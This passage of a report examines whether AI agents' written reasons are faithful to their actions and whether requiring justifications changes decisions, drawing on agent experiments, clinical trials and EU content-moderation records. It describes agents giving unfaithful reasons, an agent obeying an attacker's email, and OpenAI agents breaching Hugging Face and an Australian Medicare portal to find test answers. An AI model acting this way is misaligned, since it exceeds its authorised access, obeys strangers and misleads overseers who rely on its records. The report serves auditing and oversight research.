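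Mouseli and Moayedi ran a similar test on an agent that acts. Its job was to move unlocked files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. They wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had the model reason about each. They then gave the model one history with the reasoning it had written for the other, and recorded its next command.

Neither of the two small models tested ever moved the locked file when given its own reasoning. When given the reasoning for the unlocked version instead, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. With the same reasoning and an unlocked file, they moved it 45 and 41 times. The action followed the reasoning almost regardless of the history. In a related test, a row of dots as long as the reasoning did not prevent mistakes the way the reasoning had, so the content mattered and not just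 the extra text.

This is good evidence that reasoning written before an action can drive it. But when Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about whether the file was locked, the move changed in just one pair. The models seem to have acted on the plan at the end of the reasoning, not on the fact cited to support it, although that fact may have shaped the plan when the model first wrote it. An auditor who sees accurate evidence next to a sensible plan therefore can't assume that the evidence led to the plan.

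The result may not hold for other agents. In a harder version, where the file's status changed partway through the run, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Both models are small and come from the same developer.

A simpler question is whether an agent does what it has just written it will do. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with poker, having agents write their reasoning, a labelled decision and then a move. The label and the move differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang used a program to infer the decision from the free text instead, the apparent mismatch rate rose to 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The program was often wrong because the agents mentioned several possible moves before settling on one. An auditor who relied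 on such a program would wrongly flag many records as contradicting the action, so a separate field for the decision is worth having.

### Changing the cited fact

If an agent says it locked an account because of a forwarding rule, a company can remove the rule and see whether the agent still locks the account. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment. Their system finds an odd behaviour, edits one thing in the prompt, runs the model many times and compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the edit.

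In one case, the model Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short program that picks random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although it could return numbers above "max". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. In another case, a model invented a file name when it called a tool because it had been instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing. A reviewer who read only the tool call would have had little reason to suspect the instruction.

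To apply this to the account lock, the company would rebuild the case in a test system with a dummy account, using the same model, instructions and data. It would then run the original and several edited versions, perhaps 30 times each. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the case | Locks in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 27 |
| No forwarding rule | 25 |
| Second sign-in from Manchester instead of Singapore | 24 |
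| Both of these changes | 23 |
| Original, but without the attacker's email | 3 |

The recorded reason cites the sign-ins and the forwarding rule, but removing them hardly changes the number of locks. Removing the email, which the record omits, nearly eliminates the locks. The company should conclude that the recorded reason is unfaithful and worry about what other emailed instructions the agent will follow. If the first edit had cut the locks from 27 to 2, the company would have good evidence that the forwarding rule mattered.

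One run of each version would not be enough. This agent leaves the account alone in three of 30 runs even when nothing has changed, so if it did the same in a single run without the forwarding rule, that could easily be chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this objection to faithfulness tests in general, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if the change is 15 points or less.

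The edited case must also be one that could happen. If the company changes Singapore to Manchester in the sign-in history but leaves an alert about a new country, the agent may react to the contradiction. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) recommends treating impossible cases and edits that change more than one factor as inconclusive. The advice about multiple factors is harder to follow, because if either the sign-ins or the forwarding rule would have been enough for the agent, removing one at a time would make both look irrelevant. Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that vary one thing at a time for missing such combinations. The company therefore needs the row with both changes, even though that row can't establish which fact mattered.

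The experiments are cheap enough to run on a sample of records. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with five to 15 edits, at $1 to $2, so investigating 59 records would cost roughly $60 to $120. They mostly tested single prompts, and an agent that takes dozens of steps would cost more to rerun. The company must also have kept everything the agent could see at the time, including the email. The result describes how the agent tends to behave in this case, which is strong but indirect evidence about the run at 03:12.

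### What agents do when the evidence is missing

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, ran a version of this experiment on agents that use tools. A typical task was to refund a charge only after confirming that it was a duplicate, that it qualified for a refund and that the amount was right. In 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable and left the rest of the task unchanged.

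Without the record, the three agents, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, acted less often by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the cases. In 22 cases, the researchers instead changed the record so that it ruled the action out, and the agents acted less often by 55 to 70 points. So the agents were more sensitive to evidence against an action than to the absence of evidence for it.

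The agents acted less often when the person making the request falsely said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. They acted in six, ten and six of the 43 cases with this assurance, compared with 23, 20 and 23 without it. The assurance seems to have made the agents more careful, although an attacker might expect it to help.

Lin and colleagues also tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 131 tasks that called for a single action. Across ten combinations of model and agent software, the agent acted before it had all the required evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs in which it tried to act. The researchers didn't collect reasons, so these figures don't measure unfaithfulness, but they do show how an unfaithful record could arise. An agent that refunds a charge and then writes "confirmed as a duplicate" may have looked up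 the duplicate only after issuing the refund, or never. An auditor can detect this by checking whether the look-up happened before the refund.

### Whether a reason helps someone predict the agent

The employee could use a faithful reason to work out what would have changed the decision. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a measure. They showed one model another model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked it to predict the answer for a slightly different patient. It made the prediction once without the other model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

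```
normalized simulatability gain =
    (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
    ÷ (1 − accuracy without)
```

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. Scores for the 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ranged from 11% to 37%. This is evidence that models' explanations contain information about how they decide. But even the best model's explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions, and some of the remaining errors arose because the models' own answers varied between runs.

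Explanations can also make predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on which model wrote the explanation, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading it. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

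The same method can test reasons that a second model writes. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they interpret as a sign that models have some private knowledge of their own decisions. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

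The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Small models trained to answer yes or no may lack an ability that larger ones show when they explain freely. But even if Mayne and colleagues are right, a model has only a small advantage in explaining its own actions. A company that has a second model write the reasons probably loses little accuracy compared with asking the first model afterwards. It does lose any reasoning the first model wrote before acting, unless it gives that reasoning to the second model.

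### Reasons that belonged to a different action

Sometimes the software around a model causes a mismatch between the model's reason and the action. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied groups of agents that decided whether to dismiss security alerts or escalate them to a person. When agents could read each other's reasons, the action contradicted the model's reason in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The software had the model write a new reason for some of these (11.0% of all decisions) and left the rest (16.2%) with none. When agents could not read each other's reasons, the rate of contradiction was 3.3%.

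The researchers' method of choosing actions caused the 27.2%, so the figure is not the rate at which models misreport their reasons. The model wrote an action and a reason together. The software then looked up how likely the model had been to write each action and drew one at random according to those probabilities. If dismissal had a 55% chance, the model might write "dismiss" with a reason for dismissing, but the software would escalate the alert 45% of the time. Magistrali and Shani needed those probabilities for their forecasts of group behaviour, and they acknowledge that the contradictions and gaps are side effects of this method.

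The same thing could happen in a company's system for ordinary reasons. A safety filter might replace an account lock with a password reset, and the log might keep the reason for the lock. A reviewer could at least notice a missing or contradictory reason. Replacement reasons are more troublesome because each one fits its action even though the model wrote it afterwards. In Magistrali and Shani's data, 83.8% of the decisions had a reason in the end, but only 72.8% had one that the model wrote along with the action. A company that calculates a documented-justification rate should record which kind of reason it counts.

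### What an unfaithful reason is still good for

Defenders of recorded reasons reply that a reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the action. If the agent must write it before acting, someone can check whether the evidence is real, whether the agent has described the policy correctly, and whether the action follows from the evidence and the policy.

Wang's poker agents show that a reader can find contradictions between stated reasons and actions from the record alone. In a separate run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule it would apply and its decision. In one hand it estimated 42%, needed 16.7%, and correctly stated a rule that called for a raise, but then only matched the bet, describing its hand as marginal. Of the 653 mistakes Wang could classify, 218 were of this kind, and nearly all of those were too cautious.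 Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically reduced these contradictions from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

Such a check also exposes some unfaithful reasons. If the decision contradicts the stated rule, that rule can't be the whole explanation for it. But the check won't detect the attacker's email, because the sign-ins and the forwarding rule do support a lock. The employee could accept that this lock was justified, while the company would still have an agent that follows instructions from strangers.

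People misreport their reasons too. An analyst who locks an account because he is tired and wants to clear the queue may sincerely write that the sign-ins looked suspicious. Employers still ask analysts for reasons, and it would be odd to demand perfect self-knowledge only from software. This is a fair argument for continuing to record agents' reasons, but a weaker one for trusting them, because one agent can repeat the same misleading reason in thousands of cases. A company also has less excuse for not checking an agent's reasons, because it can rerun the agent 30 times with one fact removed, which it can't do with an analyst.

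The remaining reply is to give credit only for reasons tied to something the agent did. Shi and colleagues built *Open-Endedness Bench* on this principle. A language model picks out the claims and actions in an agent's log and must quote the log for each one, and a program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the log. A claim counts as supported or refuted only if an action the agent carried out returned evidence about it. In one run, only 33 of the agent's 59 checks changed whether the evidence supported a claim. For the account lock, "the forwarding rule points to theft" would earn credit only if the log showed that the agent had looked up the mailbox's rules. Because every quotation has a fixed place in the log, an agent can't earn credit by claiming afterwards that it had predicted a result.

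Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 runs on 12 research tasks. For two sets of tasks, they could compare the agents' claims with measured results. In a contest to speed up model training, only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed were real, compared with 29% in chip design. In the speed contest, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on an improvement that wasn't real. An agent that writes "this change helped, so I'll extend it" may be describing its reason faithfully even if the change didn't help. Its explanation would pass a test of faithfulness, so an auditor also needs to check the evidence.

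Scoring a typical run with this method took 652 requests to a language model. When a log omits the agent's reasoning, the method can't show whether that reasoning took place. The agents didn't know they were being scored, and Shi and colleagues haven't tested how far an agent trained to score well could inflate its results.

A link between a look-up and an action is also weaker evidence than it seems. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, agents acted without the decisive record in 66 runs. In 65 of those runs, they called the tool that should have supplied it, although some of the calls may have come after the action. Logs of those 65 runs would show both the right look-up and the action, even though the look-up had not given the agent the evidence it needed.

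## Does requiring records and reasons change what is decided? Evidence from practice

Having to write down a reason might make an agent act better. An agent that finds no evidence of theft to record, for example, might page an analyst instead of locking the account. A reviewer who reads the reason afterwards could also reverse the lock or rewrite clause 4. But people and software might learn to fill in a reason and otherwise act as they did before.

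The best-known version of this worry comes from *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. The book describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when checks designed for company accounts spread to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argues that audits lead an organisation to rearrange itself so that it is easy to check, and that its staff may start to care more about the procedure than its purpose. Such a company might respond to a low documented-justification rate by rewriting the prompt that produces the reasons, without checking whether its agent locks the right accounts.

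Power's thesis doesn't establish how often this happens. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses three weaknesses critics found in the thesis: it relied on British examples, it tended to draw on cases that already showed the effect, and it didn't explain what keeps the effect going. The selection of cases matters most here, because organisations harmed by paperwork provide no evidence about those that paperwork improved.

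Power has also softened the thesis. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) still argues that people who keep producing audit trails come to treat the resulting figures as facts, even when they know what the figures leave out. But it adds that an audit trail can make a value visible and practical. For example, a company that believes it locks accounts only on good evidence can't find the locks that lacked it until it records the evidence.

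### A trial with antibiotics

The best causal evidence comes from research on doctors, who often prescribe antibiotics for colds and similar infections that antibiotics don't help. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested whether asking doctors for a reason reduces these prescriptions. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months.

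One intervention prompted any clinician who ordered such an antibiotic to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed that no justification was given. If the clinician cancelled the prescription, nothing appeared. A second intervention was a pop-up box that suggested other treatments. The third was a monthly email telling clinicians whether they were "top performers" at avoiding unnecessary antibiotics.

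| Group | Unnecessary prescribing at start | After 18 months | Fall, in percentage points | Fall beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 16.0 | 5.0 (not significant) |
| Required justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 | 5.2 |

The justification requirement accounts for only about 7 points of the 18-point fall. The control group's rate also dropped by 11 points, perhaps because all the clinicians had received education on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. Still, by the end, clinicians who had to justify themselves prescribed unnecessary antibiotics less than half as often as the control group. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution,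 overstates the effect by describing the full 18 points as a reduction compared with the control group.

Most of this gain disappeared once the prompts stopped. According to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017), the justification group's rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next 12 months, while the control group's fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. (The follow-up study estimated the rates at the end of the trial slightly differently.) The gap between the groups shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The peer-comparison group's rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed below the control group's. The researchers suggest that the peer-comparison emails had a more lasting effect because they didn't depend on a prompt, and because careful prescribing may have become part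 of how those clinicians saw themselves.

The requirement seems to have changed what clinicians did while it was in force, without changing their habits much. This is a smaller problem for software, since a company can keep asking an agent for reasons as long as it runs the agent.

The trial's results are harder to apply to decisions where acting is often right. The guidelines already advised against these prescriptions, so a clinician asked for a reason would often have had no good one to write, and cancelling was both easy and correct. Locking an account, however, is often the right decision. If a company required a reason only when its agent locks an account, and not when it leaves one alone, the agent might leave more accounts unlocked, including some that a thief controls. The figures above count only unnecessary prescriptions, so they can't show whether the prompt also discouraged clinicians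 from prescribing antibiotics to patients who needed them. The clinicians had also volunteered, and may have been more willing than most to change.

### The same idea with opioids

A later trial of the same idea had a less clear result. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, studied opioid prescriptions for patients with new back pain, headaches and similar complaints who had not received an opioid in the past year. They randomly divided 48 practices into four groups. Every clinician who began to order an opioid saw a short guideline. One group also had to type a justification, another received monthly emails comparing them with their colleagues, and a third did both.

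| Group | Patients prescribed an opioid |
|---|---|
| Guideline only | 4.2% |
| Justification | 3.6% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 2.6% |
| Both | 1.9% |

After adjusting for differences between practices, the researchers estimated that the justification requirement cut the odds of an opioid prescription by 26%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a 54% cut to an 18% increase, so the trial can't establish whether the requirement reduced prescribing. The researchers had expected about 20% of patients to receive an opioid, but only 3.1% did, which left too few prescriptions for a reliable comparison.

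The requirement was also weaker than the one for antibiotics. The committees that controlled the record systems asked the researchers not to state in a patient's record that a clinician had given no justification. Clinicians who skipped the box therefore avoided the small embarrassment that the antibiotic trial had relied on. That may explain the weaker result, but this trial had no group in which to test it.

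The opioid trial is poor evidence that comparing people works better than asking them for reasons. The emails look more successful, with a 40% cut in the odds and a confidence interval that excludes zero, but the estimated cut was already 40% before the researchers sent the first email, several months into the trial. The practices that received the emails may have had more cautious clinicians.

*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials with children, found that interventions built on accountability and feedback reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescribing more consistently than other interventions. This supports the idea that requiring records and reasons changes decisions, although accountability in such trials covers more than typed justifications.

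### What people write in the box

Neither trial's main result depends on what the clinicians wrote. Other researchers have studied what doctors write in hospitals where software warns them that a drug may be dangerous and asks for a reason if they prescribe it anyway. Most of the warnings don't matter, so doctors develop alert fatigue, as analysts do.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two hospitals in Riyadh. Over two and a half years, the decision support software issued 4.4 million warnings, more than three for every drug ordered for an inpatient. Doctors overrode 95% of them. They had to choose a reason for each override from a menu, but the menu included an option stating that they had not selected a reason.

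| Recorded reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No reason selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Other menu options | 228,032 | 5.4% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

A hospital that counted every entry except "no reason selected" could report that 62% of overrides had a reason. That count includes "physician approved override" entries, which only repeat that the doctor overrode the warning. Not counting them as reasons lowers the figure to 19%. Most of the remaining entries record that somebody looked at the warning or used judgment, not what they concluded, so nobody could check them against the patient's notes. Two thirds of the free-text entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", and only about one override in a thousand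 had readable text.

This is what Power's critics of paperwork would predict, but the doctors may still have decided well. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. For warnings about duplicate drugs, which made up 80% of all warnings, they judged 32 of 37 overrides appropriate. A doctor who repeatedly sees the same harmless warning may be right to dismiss it and have nothing worth writing down.

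The exceptions were more serious. When the warning concerned a newly recorded drug allergy, the pharmacists approved only 16 of 37 overrides. Doctors could choose the same phrase from the menu for a harmless duplicate and for a drug that could cause anaphylactic shock, so a reviewer couldn't use the recorded reasons to find the dangerous cases. Asking for a reason only when the warning was serious would have produced far fewer entries and might have made them better.

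### Reasons that turned out to be promises

A specific reason can also be wrong, but someone can find that out. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied clinics affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant warnings. Clinicians there overrode 60% of warnings about drug interactions. To override a serious one, they had to pick a coded reason, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination".

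The researchers took 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often and judged 338 of them appropriate. They then read the patients' records to see whether the stated reasons held up:

| Stated reason | Overrides checked | Held up |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust the dose | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |

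Clinicians who promised to monitor a patient usually didn't. Monitoring counted only if they ordered the right test in time, within three days for one drug and 12 weeks for another. Some may have sincerely planned to monitor and then forgotten. But the plan to monitor made the prescription acceptable, and without the test the patient was exposed to the risk described in the warning. These results come from the clinicians with the highest override rates, so others may have done better.

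Reasons about the past proved true more often than promises were kept. This matters for the design of an agent's decision record, because an entry such as "locked the account; will notify the employee's manager" also contains a promise. Software could check whether the notice was sent and mark the reason as failed if it wasn't, whereas in the clinics a pharmacist had to check each record by hand.

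Slight and colleagues also found that an empty box doesn't always mean there was no reason. In 80 cases, the clinician chose "other" and wrote nothing, but the researchers found a possible reason elsewhere in the patient's notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. A documented-justification rate based on the override box alone would have counted all 80 as failures. But the researchers inferred those reasons and can't know whether the clinicians had them in mind.

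"Will monitor" is a common reason elsewhere too. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at another hospital gave it for 33% of 6,551 overrides, more than any other reason. They chose no reason for 13% and wrote free text for 0.6%.

### When a few comments are enough

Recorded reasons can also help correct the rule behind a warning. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, studied software that advised doctors in New York to reduce diabetes treatment for some patients aged 75 or over, for whom intensive treatment can do more harm than good. They wanted to know why the software had made no significant difference to prescribing in a randomised trial.

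Doctors could add an optional comment when they responded to the advice. They did so for only 764 of 66,634 alerts, or about 1%. In 308 comments, they disagreed with the guideline, for example because they saw little risk that the patient was being overtreated. In 203, they objected to how the alert fitted into their work, often because it had reached a doctor who wasn't responsible for the patient's diabetes. Another 69 mentioned what the patient wanted.

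The people who maintain the software can act on those comments, for example by sending the alert to a different doctor or explaining the guideline better. The comments aren't representative, because annoyed doctors were probably more likely to write one, so they can't be used to estimate how common each problem was. But the 764 voluntary comments were more useful to the designers than the 1.8 million entries in Riyadh that read "physician approved override". A company might likewise learn more from a few hundred careful explanations of its agent's most serious actions than from one sentence about every routine action, such as a password reset.

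### Billions of statements of reasons

The largest attempt to make organisations record reasons is the EU's Digital Services Act. When an online platform removes a post, suspends an account or restricts a product listing, it must give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. Platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Software makes many of these decisions, and the platform must disclose in each statement whether software made the decision.

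The European Commission's page for the database lists 3,804,771,378 statements in the latest 180 days, or about 21 million a day. According to Maynard's *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a site that charts the data, a few marketplaces dominate the totals, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings in a month. The total therefore can't show how often platforms explain the decisions people care about most, such as closing an account.

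Researchers found that many of the early statements were vague or contradictory. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo et al., 2023) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own published reports, much as an auditor would compare an agent's log with a cloud provider's. A substantial share of the data was inconsistent, with X's the most so. The platforms also used the database's fields in different ways, so a difference between two platforms could reflect their rules or just how they filled in the form.

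Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), studied a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains, since outsiders could previously learn very little about individual decisions. But the form left platforms so much discretion that compliance remained a problem. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) similarly concludes that a platform can meet the formal requirements while providing only minimal or vague details.

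The database's original list of violations included "scope of platform service", which could cover almost anything a platform doesn't allow. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) suggests that platforms may rely on such catch-all categories partly because the form is poorly designed, and not only because they are unwilling to say more. If a platform's rule, such as a ban on reselling concert tickets, matches nothing on the list, the platform still has to choose a category. The hospital menu in Riyadh had the same weakness, since a doctor could easily have a good reason that matched none of the options.

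The Commission has since tightened the reporting rules, adopting common templates for platforms' summary reports in November 2024 and updating the database's form to match them in July 2025. This should make platforms easier to compare. It does less for the reasons themselves, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests whether a record preserves what someone would need to examine a decision later. The updated form has 35 fields, but they provide enough information to fully answer only four of the study's ten questions. For instance, the Act requires a statement to include how the user can challenge the decision, but the form has no field for this.

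*Record Sufficiency* doesn't treat the gaps as a defect of the database, which is meant to provide transparency on a huge scale. A copy without personal data can't identify the post or the person. The study examined only database entries, and the notices that platforms sent to users may contain more. Vague entries are therefore good evidence that the public can't check the platforms' reasons, but weaker evidence that the affected users can't.

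### Did the statements change any decisions?

Users filed 165 million appeals with the platforms themselves over two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. The platforms reversed about 30% of the challenged decisions, or roughly 50 million. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

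Fifty million reversals are a large practical benefit, but it's unclear how many of them resulted from the stated reasons. The Act gave users both a right to reasons and better ways to appeal, and a seller who knows her product is legal can appeal without learning why the platform removed it. Separating the two effects would require a comparison, such as sending half of users a specific reason and half a general one, then measuring how often each group appealed and won.

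People are more likely to appeal when they think they can win, and most never appeal, so the 30% figure can't be read as the share of all platform decisions that are wrong. The 165 million appeals in two years equal less than 5% of the number of statements that platforms filed in the latest six months alone.

It's also hard to tell whether having to give reasons made platforms more careful, because there was no public record of individual decisions before the database opened. A fall in removals could mean that platforms were acting more carefully, that users were posting less forbidden material, or that companies had changed their rules.

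### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face intrusion

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested how much investigators could establish from the records agents leave behind. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

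Hugging Face then reconstructed the attack, recovering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's account quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators took most of the detail from logs that the agent left on an outside service where it had been running code, and matched these against Hugging Face's own records. The two sets were more useful together because the agent's logs contained the commands and the company's records showed what those commands did to its systems.

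Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion quickly, considering how much there was to read. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published its reconstruction on 27 July, two weeks after cutting off access. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company first tried Anthropic's models, which refused to analyse the logs because they contained live attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving its systems. An organisation that expects to audit its agents with a language model should test in advance whether the model will analyse logs that contain attack commands.

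Hugging Face still had to correct the reconstruction because it had at first misdescribed how long the intrusion lasted. It later explained that the whole recovered campaign took about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its own systems. The difference determines which logs investigators have to search.

Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did, but not everything about who had sent them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have some credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. The two companies discovered the connection when they compared notes. OpenAI's full technical report followed in late August, about a month after a list of the agents' actions was published, and traced related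 behaviour back to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the report identified two models, with an unreleased research model responsible for most of the intrusion.

The agents' purpose is the closest thing here to a reason. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they had been given, and that a Hugging Face investigator thought they were exploring what they could do rather than trying to break things. This explanation is convincing because the agents went to data that might contain the answers, and OpenAI could confirm which test it had given them. But the investigators inferred the purpose from the agents' actions and task, whereas a reason recorded before each action might have shown when an agent first treated another company's systems as part of the test.

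The number of missing actions is also unknown. Hugging Face described the 17,600 only as the actions it could recover, and nobody can calculate a coverage rate without an independent count of all actions.

### What investigators learned about the Medicare portal

In the other incident, an OpenAI agent got into the portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had been researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It took much longer for anyone to notice:

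| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing its models' activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's cyber security authority | 89 |

These dates come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI attributed the 30 days between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then sent the notice to a public mailbox meant for reports of security flaws. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems never detected the intrusion, and that the official investigation will examine why.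 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays in Canberra.

OpenAI evidently had enough of a record to find the intrusion, but nobody identified it for 54 days. A coverage rate would not have revealed this problem, because it counts an unread log the same as one checked daily. An organisation that wants records to lead to corrections should also measure how long it takes for a person to look at a serious action.

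The investigators could say that the agent had viewed internal file names and unpublished statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any patient's records. In late September, however, the public still didn't know what the agent had written to an internal server, or whether it had also got into three other government systems. If the portal didn't record which files a visitor opened, a search would find no evidence of opened patient files even if the agent had opened some. A better reason to believe OpenAI's statement is that the portal doesn't hold individual records.

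Neither company's investigation can show whether requiring agents to record reasons would have prevented the intrusions. An agent that had to write "the portal refused my request, so I will look for another way in" might have stopped. It might also have written that and continued, in which case a program that scanned the reasons could have alerted somebody in June instead of August. The second possibility seems more promising because it doesn't require the agent to be deterred by what it writes.

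### The missing experiment with agents

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent of the antibiotic trial on AI agents, requiring some to record a reason before each consequential action and comparing what they did with the actions of agents under no such requirement. Chang and Chang, who designed the rule that blocks lasting changes without a record, have left a full test of their system to future work.

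Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments with file-moving agents and Wang's with poker-playing agents come closest to testing whether requiring a record changes decisions, but they changed the agents' reasoning or instructions instead. Both suggest that what an agent writes before acting can change what it does. But most agents already produce some reasoning before they act, and it isn't clear that copying part of it into a decision record would affect their actions any further.

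The results for doctors may not apply to agents either. Kraemer and colleagues say the method works through concern for reputation, because people follow a norm more closely when colleagues can see that they have broken it. An agent has no reputation among colleagues to protect. If requiring a reason improves its actions, the more likely cause is that writing the reason makes it look for evidence it would otherwise have skipped. That could work even if no one reads the record, whereas the doctors' prompt probably depended on their expectation that someone might.

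A company could test this fairly cheaply by randomly dividing suspicious sign-ins among three versions of the same agent: one that acts as usual, one that must first write a reason citing evidence, and one whose written reason must also pass a check by a separate program before the agent can lock the account. Analysts who don't know which version handled a case would judge whether it was right to lock the account or leave it alone. If 10% of the usual agent's decisions are wrong, the company would need about 1,350 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 7%. The analysts would have to examine the accounts the agents left alone as carefully as the ones they locked. Otherwise, an agent that left accounts alone to avoid having to give a reason would appear to have improved.
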